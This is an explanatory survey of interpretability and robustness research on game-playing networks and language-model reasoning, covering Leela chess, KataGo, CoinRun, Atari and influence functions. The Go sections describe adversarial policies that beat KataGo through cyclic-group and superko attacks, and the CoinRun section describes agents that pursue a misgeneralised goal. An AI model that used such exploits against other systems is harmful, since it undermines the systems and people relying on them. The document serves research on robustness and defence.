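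This procedure differs from the full tree search in chess engines, which scores a separate position for each sequence of moves. The Sokoban network extends pieces of many paths at once on a single board. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for scores attached to competing plans and found none, although they had low confidence in this negative result. The later work found something partly similar, since a stronger path suppresses a weaker one, but the network compares them square by square.

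The difference affects which plan the network chooses. Every step incurs a penalty in training, so a program that scored complete plans would subtract more for a longer route. The path channels don't contain this penalty. The network usually takes the shorter route only because that route's two ends meet sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take a longer one. Bush and colleagues call the method similar to a parallel search from both ends, which is fair if "search" need not mean building and scoring a tree.

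### Reading a move from every layer

A network can find a good line and still choose another move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek examined how the Leela network's preferred move changes from layer to layer. They used the logit lens, a technique that applies the network's policy output to earlier layers. The policy output normally takes the activations after the last layer as input. To apply it after layer 8, for example, the researchers set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept the steps that rescale the activations, and passed the result to the policy output. Unlike a probe, the logit lens needs no training, so it cannot learn to solve the puzzle itself.

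The 15 layers are numbered from 0 to 14, and the policies from different layers played a tournament against each other. The table gives some of the ratings and the probabilities of two moves in one puzzle. In this puzzle, the player to move can force checkmate by sacrificing the queen with a capture on f1, and every other move loses.

| Policy read after | Tournament rating | Queen takes f1 (wins) | Queen to c8 (loses) |
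|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 351 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Layer 0 | 609 | 45.7% | 0.0% |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 66.5% | 0.0% |
| Layer 11 | 1117 | 60.3% | 0.1% |
| Layer 12 | 1356 | 88.3% | 0.1% |
| Layer 13 | 1670 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Layer 14 (normal output) | 2268 | 5.8% | 37.0% |

The ratings rise throughout, with most of the gain in the last three layers. In the puzzle, however, those layers first strengthen the right move and then discard it in favour of a quiet retreat that loses.

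A right answer in an early layer does not prove look-ahead. In the table, queen takes f1 is already the favourite after layer 0, when the network has hardly begun to combine information from different squares. Early layers generally favour captures, and the winning move here happens to be a capture. The rise to 88.3 per cent at layer 12 is more suggestive, because that layer contains the head that Jenner and colleagues identified. When the researchers removed the single weight in that head linking the destinations of the first and third moves, the final probability of queen takes f1 fell from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent.

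### Right moves that the output drops

The researchers found 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which the network ranked the right move first at some earlier stage but not in its output. Their filter was nearly the same as the one Jenner and colleagues used, and 23,601 puzzles that the network solved passed the same filter. To count as forgotten, a puzzle also had to be one where the network gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50 per cent once the earlier moves had been played. The network could therefore finish the line if someone else played the first move.

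The right line involved a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of these puzzles, and in 68.3 per cent the network chose a quiet move instead. Almost half the lines ended in checkmate.

The researchers then repeated the look-ahead tests and found the same signals, although somewhat weaker. Patching the third move's destination again had an unusually large effect, exceeding a threshold based on random squares in 85.9 per cent of the puzzles where they could make the comparison. A probe found the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles. Removing the single weight in layer 12 lowered the log-odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of cases, much as it had in solved puzzles.

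The researchers also tested whether look-ahead produced the right answer in the earlier layers. They took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move was still the favourite after layer 13. Removing the single weight took the move out of first place in 29.9 per cent of them, compared with 9.8 per cent when the head's other 4,095 weights were removed. Removing the single weight together with a similar one in layer 13 raised the figure to 44.4 per cent. These are minimum estimates, because the information may reach the first move by other routes. Still, for many forgotten puzzles there is no direct evidence that the earlier answer depended on look-ahead, and some of those answers may have come from a bias towards captures and checks.

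The value output rated the position after the right move above the position after the network's own choice in 97.0 per cent of forgotten puzzles. But it gave the player an average winning chance of only 21.6 per cent before the right move, compared with 75.6 per cent after it. One part of the computation favours the winning move, but neither final output reflects this until the move has been played, so it would be too strong to say that the whole network recognises the win and then ignores it.

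### Steering against safe moves

The researchers suspected that the last layers favour safe moves. They measured this with terms from the hand-written evaluation in Stockfish 8, such as king safety. If a layer gives 70 per cent to a move that improves king safety by 0.2 and 30 per cent to one that reduces it by 0.1, its average preference for king safety is 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.11. On 10,000 positions from computer chess games, early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the king and reduced the opponent's threats.

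This pattern could be a coincidence, so they also changed it directly, using a method called steering. They calculated which change in the activations would make the network more inclined to reduce the opponent's threats, then shifted the activations in the opposite direction. Steering worked best at layer 13, just before the output.

On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, steering raised the share solved from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent. The researchers chose the steering strength on one half of the puzzles and measured the result on the other. With the strength fixed at its best value for the whole set, the network newly solved 519 puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved without steering. The same setting recovered 71.7 per cent of the separate collection of forgotten puzzles. Shifting the activations in random directions helped much less.

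One objection is that steering may simply make the network play more captures and checks, which are often right in puzzles. The researchers found that the chess terms most closely linked to such moves tended to work better for steering. But three of their four safety terms, including the opponent's threats, worked better than this link predicted.

Steering also solved 34.4 per cent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it does more than restore answers the network had already found. The 71.7 per cent is therefore a less direct measure of how often a preference for safety had overruled look-ahead, but it is still strong evidence that this preference contributes to the mistakes. The gain on puzzles also doesn't show that the steered network would win more games. Miłosz and colleagues, for example, trained a network further, which improved its puzzle score but made its play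 much weaker.

### Habits from common cases

The training method does not seem to have taught the network to avoid these sacrifices. Leela's policy learns to match the visit shares of an external search, so the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles with its original training settings. On average, the search gave the right move 93.1 per cent of its visits, and that move received the most visits in 99.4 per cent of puzzles. These positions probably never occurred in training, but if they had, the network's training target would have been close to the right answer.

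The most likely explanation is that the network learned a tendency from common positions and applied it to rare ones. Giving up a queen is usually a mistake, so a network that avoids it will usually be right. The last layer improves play overall, raising the rating from 1670 to 2268, but in 77.5 per cent of forgotten puzzles the policy after layer 13 was closer to the training target than the final policy. Training lowers the average loss, and a tendency that helps in thousands of ordinary positions can lower that average even if it gives the wrong answer in a few unusual ones.

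Search can correct the habit, but it takes longer than it would with the earlier policy from layer 13. When the engine could examine only eight positions, it solved 53.7 per cent of forgotten puzzles with its normal policy and 75.3 per cent with the layer 13 policy. With 800 positions, the figures were 97.8 and 98.6 per cent, but a network that plays without search doesn't get this correction.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* lists three main limitations. It does not explain exactly how the network implements its preference for safety. The researchers found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, but they tested the causes in only one. They also measured safety with Stockfish's terms, which score the position after a single move and may not match the features the network uses.

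## Where learned play fails: changed games and opponents who seek out weaknesses

In the forgotten puzzles, a chess network stopped choosing winning moves in ordinary chess. Networks can fail more badly when someone changes the game, or when an opponent steers towards positions that the networks misjudge. These positions do not arise in the same way as the training data, so the theoretical limits on average error do not cover them.

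Mészáros and colleagues distinguish two abilities that a chess network might keep in this situation. Rule extrapolation means obeying the rules in unfamiliar positions, and strategy adaptation means choosing good moves there. They trained a network with about 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's best move on 525 million boards, after removing every board that players can reach only by promoting a pawn. Unlike Leela, this network can choose an illegal move, because it picks from a fixed list of 1,968 moves. The share of its moves that are legal therefore measures how well it learned the rules.

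### Legal moves on unfamiliar boards

The researchers tested the network on two ordinary sets of positions and six unfamiliar ones. In the most extreme set, White has two to four rooks and three to fifteen knights, while Black has only a king.

| Positions | Legal moves | Same as Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary test games | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
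| Puzzles with promoted pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Extra pieces, such as a third queen | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Two bishops on squares of one colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Starting pieces in any order | 97.0% | 22.8% | 84.6% |
| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

In a position with 30 legal moves, a move picked at random from the full list would be legal about 1.5 per cent of the time. Even a rate of 90.2 per cent legal moves is therefore strong evidence that the network learned how the pieces move, largely independently of the boards it saw them on.

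In the puzzles with promoted pieces, the network's few illegal moves all involved moving a piece that was pinned to its own king. This happened in four of the 342 puzzles that contained a pinned piece. Each time, the piece moved in its usual way, but the network failed to account for an attack from elsewhere on the board.

These percentages are averages over sampled boards, and an opponent could look for the exceptions. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes such a test for networks that predict the next move from a written list of moves. The attacking program chooses the legal move that leads the network to give the highest probability to an illegal reply. Another version uses a probe that reads the board from the network's activations, and chooses the move that leads to the largest probe error.

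### Good moves on unfamiliar boards

The network adapted well to the puzzles with promoted pieces. It solved 54.7 per cent of them completely, compared with 58.8 per cent of ordinary puzzles. Its agreement with Stockfish fell much further on the other unfamiliar boards, but those figures are harder to interpret. A puzzle has one clearly best move, but a player with three queens can often win in many ways, so the network can disagree with Stockfish and still choose a winning move.

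The top-ten figures mean very little for the starting positions. White has at most 20 legal first moves, and Stockfish and the network both rarely move a pawn only one square, so about 12 likely moves remain. A move chosen at random from those 12 would be among any given ten of them 83 per cent of the time.

In 695 of the 959 Chess960 positions, the network opened by moving the c-pawn or d-pawn two squares, as players often do in standard chess. Stockfish chose one of these two moves in only 267 positions and varied its first move much more with the arrangement of the pieces. The network seems to have carried over opening moves that suit the standard arrangement better than they suit the others.

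The network shows no sign of adapting to the boards full of knights and rooks. Such a board has roughly 70 legal moves, so a random legal move would match Stockfish's first choice about 1.4 per cent of the time and be among its top ten about 14 per cent of the time. The network's results are almost the same. Many of its moves may still keep White in a winning position, even when they differ from Stockfish's choices, because White's advantage is so large.

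### Whole games of Chess960 and Horde

Mészáros and colleagues held their tournament against weakened versions of Stockfish, numbered 0 to 4, in standard chess, Chess960 and Horde. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king. White wins by checkmate, and Black wins by capturing every white piece. Stockfish cannot play Horde, so the researchers used Fairy-Stockfish, a version for chess variants.

| | Standard | Chess960 | Horde |
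|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | 99.9% | 99.4% | 96.0% |
| Points won in the tournament | 61% | 36% | 15% |
| Place among six players | 3rd | 5th | 6th |
| Elo compared with the level 2 engine | +115 | −124 | −360 |
| Lichess rating | 1550 | 1571 | 1178 |

The network's rating relative to the level 2 engine was 239 points lower in Chess960 than in standard chess. That engine searches the same way in both games, so it is a reasonable fixed opponent, though each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points. Full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in the Chess960 games, so the network's trouble extended beyond the opening. The middlegames that followed must still have differed from standard ones in ways that weakened its play.

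On Lichess, however, the network's ratings for the two games were almost equal. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people, like the network, rely on familiar patterns and memorised openings. If so, Chess960 would weaken both the network and its human opponents, but not an engine that searches.

This explanation is plausible, but the Lichess ratings are poor evidence for it. Ruoss and colleagues' network played against people in 57 per cent of its Chess960 games but only 14 per cent of its standard games, and against bots in the rest. Its rating was almost 600 points higher against people than against bots, so the change of opponents alone could hide a large drop in strength. Lichess also keeps separate ratings for the two games. The Chess960 rating is also odd. The network scored 0.30 per game against opponents with an average rating of 2041, which would suggest a rating of about 1890 if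 every opponent were rated 2041. The opponents may instead have been a mixture of very strong bots and much weaker people.

The gap between obeying the rules and playing well is clearest in Horde. The network made legal moves 96 per cent of the time but won only 76 of its 500 games, 31 as White and 45 as Black. (The paper's text gives 76 as the wins for Black, but its results table shows that this is the total.) As Black, the network often captured pawns, which is a good habit in standard chess and is also the way to win Horde. Its better results as Black are weak evidence that it adapted to the new objective, since Black also wins slightly more often among Lichess players.

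### When a habit replaces the goal

In other games, a habit that worked throughout training can lead an agent away from the objective. CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents (programs that learn by trial and error from rewards) to play it. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right end of the level during training.

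The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills but behaves as if it had a different objective. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

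During training, running to the right earned the same reward as seeking the coin, because the coin was always at the right-hand end. The computer generated a wide variety of levels, which helped the agent learn to deal with obstacles, but it never moved the coin away from that end. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents went for it much more often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar improvement after training with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level. Those agents could also find coins placed much further left.

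The share of coins collected can make the failure look smaller than it is. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.1 per cent of levels, but an agent that could not see the coin got it in 55.5 per cent, because the coin often lay on its path. The difference of 3.6 points might arise because the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, so it does not show that the agent was looking for the coin.

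Langosco and colleagues found other versions of the problem. One agent had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When they offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Nothing in its training favoured shape over colour, so the outcome depended on the learning method's inductive bias, its tendency to learn some patterns rather than others. It is debatable whether choosing the gem was a mistake.

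In another game, agents earned rewards only for opening chests, each of which used up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agents often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though the extra keys brought no reward.

### Shortcuts in Atari games

A trained agent can also depend on a clue that the task doesn't require. In the Atari game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The computer's paddle follows the ball up and down, so an agent can estimate the ball's height from that paddle's position. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, changed the game so that the computer's paddle stays still while the ball travels towards the agent. This should not make the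 ball harder to return, but the agents play worse without the clue.

Changing the game revealed more than mapping which parts of the screen affect an agent's choice. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks sensible, and did not expose the shortcut.

Blüml and colleagues tested agents on about 30 variations of 17 games, most of which simplified the original. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and one variation stops all the cars. The agents had trained on 200 million frames of each original game, more than five weeks of continuous play at normal speed. Every type of agent scored much lower on the variations overall.

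About 130 people each practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and a variation for another 15. They scored much higher on the variation in 11 of the 15 games and noticeably higher in two more. They scored slightly lower in Bank Heist, where the variation added police cars, and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changed the maze. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, scored less than half as much on the variation in 10 of the 15 games, although its average on the variations was still above that of expert human players.

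The comparison between people and agents is not entirely even. People had practised more by the time they reached the variation, and as beginners they had more room to improve than agents that already played far better. People also knew from everyday life that a stationary car is less dangerous than a moving one, whereas the agents had only seen moving cars. These differences could account for some of the human improvement, but they do not explain why so many agents lost most of their skill when the task became easier.

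Agents that receive a list of the objects on the screen instead of its pixels were almost unaffected by changes of colour, but most still did much worse when the gameplay changed. The performance of one type, which chooses its actions with simple decision trees, fell by less than 30 per cent in 9 of the 15 games. Listing the objects therefore helps, but an agent can still learn a shortcut from their positions, as in Pong.

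### A weakness in the strongest Go engines

Researchers changed the game in these examples, but in Go, attackers beat far stronger engines by playing legal moves in the normal game.

KataGo normally beats any human. In July 2026 it lost 2–1 to Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, who started each game with two extra stones on the board. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that the two stones were worth roughly 18 points and that KataGo could consider 26,000 variations in its 20 seconds per move. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), many experts had thought that even one win would be a success, and Shin was still not confident that he could beat KataGo consistently with two stones.

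Go players take turns placing stones on a grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. If the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is normally safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once.

A cyclic group is a group of stones that joins up with itself to form a loop. In the attack, the opponent keeps a small group of stones inside the loop and gradually surrounds the loop from outside. If the loop has five liberties left and no eyes, the opponent needs five more moves to capture it, as with a group of any other shape. A human player can follow the stones round the loop, count the liberties and see that the group needs defending. KataGo often treats such a group as safe until it is too late to save it, then loses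 dozens of stones at once.

### How researchers found the attack

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another network to beat KataGo. This adversary started with random parameters and learned by playing fixed copies of KataGo, facing stronger versions as it improved. In its tree search, the adversary used its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to KataGo's parameters.

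The first adversary exploited an easier weakness. When KataGo played without search, the adversary tricked it into ending the game by passing while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers blocked this with a rule against early passing and trained a new adversary, which found the cyclic attack. This adversary beat the original KataGo in 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, far more than it needs to beat the best humans. Training it took about 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's own training.

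The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats human amateurs, but amateurs can beat the adversary, which is not a strong Go player. Under ordinary ratings, a player who beats KataGo would be expected to easily beat anyone KataGo beats. For most of a game against the adversary, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent. That estimate often drops sharply only one move before KataGo loses its loop of stones.

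A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. The expert won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot nine extra stones. The attack therefore does not depend on an exact sequence of moves that only a computer could find.

The adversary can also sometimes beat engines it never trained against. It won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other engines stronger than humans. These rates are low but remarkable for a program that loses to amateurs, and in these games it was still predicting the replies of the engine it had trained against.

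### Three attempts to defend against it

KataGo's developers responded by adding the missing positions to its training. From December 2022, 0.08 per cent of its self-play games began with a cyclic attack under way, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a per cent. A network from May 2023 beat the original adversary in all 50 test games, using only 32 search visits per move. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47 per cent of games against the same network, which was then using 4,096 visits per move.

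*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence on later networks and also tested two other defences. The results below show how often different adversaries won. Tseng and colleagues estimate that 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play.

| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
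| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | New cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Separate cyclic adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Separate cyclic adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
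| Transformer engine | Further-trained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27 per cent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of its work. In February 2024, the developer of KataGo added positions from this attack and the gift attack to the program's training. The May 2024 network still lost most of its games to a new adversary that built a larger, oblong loop.

The gift attack relies on superko, a rule that forbids moves that repeat an earlier position of the whole board, rather than on a loop. The adversary creates a shape in which KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could capture one in return. Superko blocks the recapture, and the adversary can then rescue a group that had seemed lost. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its input even marks the moves that the rule forbids.

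In the second defence, the researchers alternated between training KataGo against an adversary and training the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. In each defence round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its normal play. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries almost every time. The researchers then trained an adversary that had played no part in the series. It found another cyclic attack, using less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the improved KataGo.

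This defence made attacks harder. The separate adversary won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but hardly any at 4,096, and further training did not help much. The last adversary in the series still won 42 per cent at 65,536 visits, but its training used about a quarter as much computation as the victim's. A human would find the different loops about equally easy to handle, whereas training KataGo on some of them left it vulnerable to others.

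For the third defence, the researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer and trained the new network through its own self-play. A convolutional network mainly passes information between neighbouring points, so it might struggle to follow a large loop. With 32,768 visits per move, the transformer engine played at roughly the level of the best human players and won two of three games against professionals. Even with twice as many visits, it lost 78 per cent of games to an adversary that had some further training. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5 per cent of games to the original adversary, which had never trained against it.

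### Why the networks misjudge loops

The transformer's losses show that the weakness can occur without convolution. The network's design may still matter, and Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer would do better. They also cite work on a network combining convolution with a transformer, which was more robust to cyclic positions than a convolutional network but still vulnerable.

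A more likely cause is the narrow range of positions in self-play. Both players use the same network, so neither has much reason to create a loop that the network rates as safe for the other side. If loops are rare in the games, the network gets little training on them, and its mistakes remain. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer argues that self-play covers ordinary capturing races fairly well, but that too little of what the network learns from them carries over to loops.

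In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's developer, David Wu, also suggests how a useful heuristic might go wrong, using the example of a common test for whether an eye is real. If the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to the eye, it is usually false, because the stones around it are not all connected and the opponent can capture some of them. This test works for nearly all groups, but it can fail in the rare case where a group forms a loop, because those stones may be connected the long way round, which makes the eye real.

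This example shows how a network could misjudge loops, but it cannot fully explain the attack. A network that applied the eye rule too strictly would treat a safe loop as endangered, whereas KataGo loses because it makes the opposite mistake. Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the network by comparing its activations on two almost identical positions, in which one stone made the difference between a loop and an open chain. The activations were similar up to layer 25, then differed strongly in a few places at layer 26. Training on cyclic positions changed the same activations. These results narrow down where the mistake arises but do not explain the computation that produces it.

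Wu gives a similar explanation of the gift attack. The same shape often appears in ordinary games, where the superko rule almost never matters and giving up the two stones is harmless. When Wu changed the superko rule in the input, the network's predictions for these positions stayed the same. The network had apparently learned to ignore the rule, which is right in more than 99.9 per cent of positions.

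### Why more search helps only partly

The adversary won 97 per cent of its games against the original KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, and 72 per cent when it used 10 million. The second figure comes from only 50 games, but the attack clearly still worked against an amount of search that would take over an hour per move on good home hardware.

The search relies on the same network that misjudges the loop. The policy gives little probability to moves that would save the group, because the group appears safe. The value estimates also rate later positions as wins while the loop is still on the board, so averaging these estimates does not cancel the errors. The search gets reliable evidence only when it follows the right moves almost to the capture.

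If the search gives the critical move a tenth of its visits at each step, it needs about 10,000 visits to get one visit four steps down the critical line, and about 10 million to get one seven steps down. Real searches shift their visits as they evaluate more positions, but this tends to help little while every evaluation shows KataGo winning.

Search corrects the gift attack more easily, which Wu attributes to the attack needing only two or three moves to show its effect. Search also became more useful after the nine rounds of attack and defence, at least against the separate adversary. A likely reason is that the improved network recognised the danger earlier, so search didn't have to look as many moves ahead before its evaluations changed.

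### KataGo's present state

KataGo is still being trained, and its website reports that volunteers have contributed more than 95 million self-play games since November 2020. In April 2026 the project added a large new network, which is now the strongest of its networks with a reliable rating. According to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, the project has since released transformer networks, which make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. The earlier transformer engine had the same cyclic weakness, so the new design is unlikely to remove it without suitable training data.

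In the interview with Go Magic, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of cyclic positions it used to get wrong, because its developers have added many examples. But loops can differ in size, eyes, liberties, and the groups inside and around them, so there are far more combinations than anyone can add by hand. Wu considers the underlying problem unsolved and expects some combinations to still defeat the network.

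## How language models handle problems they have not seen

KataGo's developers can check how often loops occurred in its training games because the program played those games itself. Establishing that a question is new to a large language model is much harder. These models train on trillions of tokens, drawn from a large share of everything people have written, so a question that looks new may have appeared in the training data in different words or another language.

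Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) explain in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* that the usual method of holding back test cases no longer works at the scale of large language models. Many standard test questions also appear in the training data. Searches for exact wording miss rephrased copies, which can still raise a model's score.

Keeping a test secret protects it only partly, because a model can still train on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives evidence from the foundation's earlier tests, which used puzzles made of coloured grids. The testers gave Google's Gemini 3 the grids as numbers, without naming the test or the colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, matching the test's colour code, so its training data must have included a good deal of material about these puzzles. A developer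 can also have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the correct ones. The secret puzzles are then in-distribution, even though no one outside the foundation has seen them.

Language models also differ from chess networks in how much they can compute before answering. Leela's policy network has to choose a move after 15 layers. A language model writes one token at a time and takes everything it has written so far as input for the next token. To work out (7 − 4) × 7, it can write down that 7 − 4 is 3 and then multiply 3 by 7. A longer text therefore allows more steps of computation, because the text stores the intermediate results.

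A model can do much better on new problems when it retains its earlier reasoning. In July 2026 OpenAI tested its model GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 7.8 per cent when the test software discarded its reasoning after every action, and 38.3 per cent when the software kept the reasoning and summarised the older parts.

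### Tracing an answer to its training documents

Since researchers can rarely prove that a question is new, Ruis and colleagues asked which training documents had affected the answer. The direct way to find out is to remove a document, train the model again and compare the answers, but this is far too expensive to do for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. For a model with a single parameter θ, the formula is:

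influence = −(∂f/∂θ) × (1/H) × (∂L/∂θ)

Here f is the logarithm of the probability the model gives its answer, and L is the model's loss on the document. H is the curvature of the total training loss, and the larger it is, the less θ shifts when the document's weight in training changes. Suppose that as θ increases, f rises at a rate of 0.2 and L falls at a rate of 0.3, and that H is 2. The influence is then −0.2 × (−0.3) / 2 = 0.03. This is positive, so giving the document more weight in training would have made the answer more likely. Apart from H, this is much the same multiplication of rates that Domingos used to compare two inputs.

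H has a row and a column for every parameter, so researchers have to approximate it for models with billions of parameters. Ruis and colleagues checked their approximation on a smaller problem. They removed the most influential documents from the data used to train a model further, repeated that training, and found that accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

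They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical ones. The mathematical tasks were two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line between two points, and solving linear equations. For every question, the researchers ranked the same 5 million documents from the training data by influence, then looked for the answer in the top 500:

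| Questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical | 7.4% | 0% |

(The 7.4 per cent is only two questions, which would be 5 per cent of 40.) The sample did contain some of the answers to the mathematical questions. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a partial search found documents that contained the answer to one of the steps but ranked below the top 500.

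The influential documents for mathematical questions often showed how to solve that kind of problem. For the larger model, the top 100 documents for every slope question included at least one that gave the method as a formula or computer code. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, although the questions used different numbers. This overlap was mostly absent for factual questions and for control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning. Most of the overlap comes from the method, though some seems to come from the way the documents set out their steps.

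This is good evidence against the narrow memory account for these questions, since the models do not seem to depend on having seen the same sum before. It doesn't show that the models carry out the method internally. A model may learn which steps to write down from a document about slopes, but get the result of each subtraction from heuristics like those Nikankin and colleagues found.

In the larger model, influence was slightly more concentrated for reasoning than for recalling facts. This was unexpected, because if a model draws on many documents to reason and a few to recall a fact, influence should be more concentrated for facts. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, but they also say the difference could be noise.

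The 5 million documents are also only a small sample of the training data. Rare documents outside the sample might matter more for reasoning than any document in it. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the documents they found were clearly relevant. They left the later stage of training, which teaches a model to follow instructions, out of their analysis and treated the attention part of the network as fixed. Their models could do only simple mathematics reliably, so the results may not carry over to the far stronger models of 2026.

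### Search trees in written reasoning

When a language model plays a board game, its written reasoning often looks like a tree search, with candidate moves, replies and further moves. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the later moves in these trees affect which move the model chooses.

The researchers used a form of four-in-a-row on a board with four rows and nine columns. Players take turns to fill any empty square, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game is less common online than chess, so a model is less likely to have memorised good play. Twenty-seven models played 1,404 games against each other. The researchers obtained the full reasoning for 14 of them, 9,696 texts in total. The companies behind the other 13, including OpenAI and Anthropic, release only summaries.

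GPT-5 converted each text into a tree of the moves it mentioned. A person did the same for 140 texts, and the two trees matched exactly in 75 per cent of cases, with mostly small differences in the rest. On average, the models' deepest lines were between 1 and 3.5 moves long, compared with an estimated 4 to 6 for people playing the same game. Models that wrote about more candidate moves won more often. Once the researchers took the number of candidate moves into account, longer lines made no measurable difference to how often the models won.

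They then tried to predict each model's move from its tree. They scored positions with a weighted sum, much like Shannon's, that counted each side's unfinished lines and its pieces near the centre. They compared four decision rules:

- The full-tree rule applies minimax to the whole tree.
- The myopic rule scores only the position directly after each candidate move and ignores everything later.
- The discount rule mixes the two, giving the later positions a share γ and the immediate position the rest.
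- The no-tree rule ignores the written reasoning and scores every legal move.

Suppose a model has written about two moves and one reply to each:

| Move | Score after the move | Score after the reply | Myopic value | Full-tree value | Discount value, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −2 | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The myopic rule favours A, because it ignores the strong reply. The other two favour B.

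The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough data. On turns where only one of these two rules was right, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. When the researchers fitted γ to each model's moves, the value was close to zero every time. The no-tree rule made the worst predictions, so the list of candidate moves does help predict the choice.

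A good fit does not prove that the later moves have no effect. Chen and colleagues therefore deleted parts of the reasoning from three models, had each model continue from the shortened text, and counted how often its move changed:

| Paragraphs deleted | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final decision and everything about the chosen move | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
| The final decision and everything about the most discussed rejected move | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
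| As in the first row, but keeping paragraphs on the chosen move and its immediate consequences | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| As in the third row, but also keeping the longer lines | 3.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |

The written reasoning affects the model's move, since deleting the discussion of the chosen move often led the model to choose a different one. Keeping only the paragraphs about immediate consequences prevented most of these changes, and keeping the longer lines of play as well added at most 2.1 percentage points.

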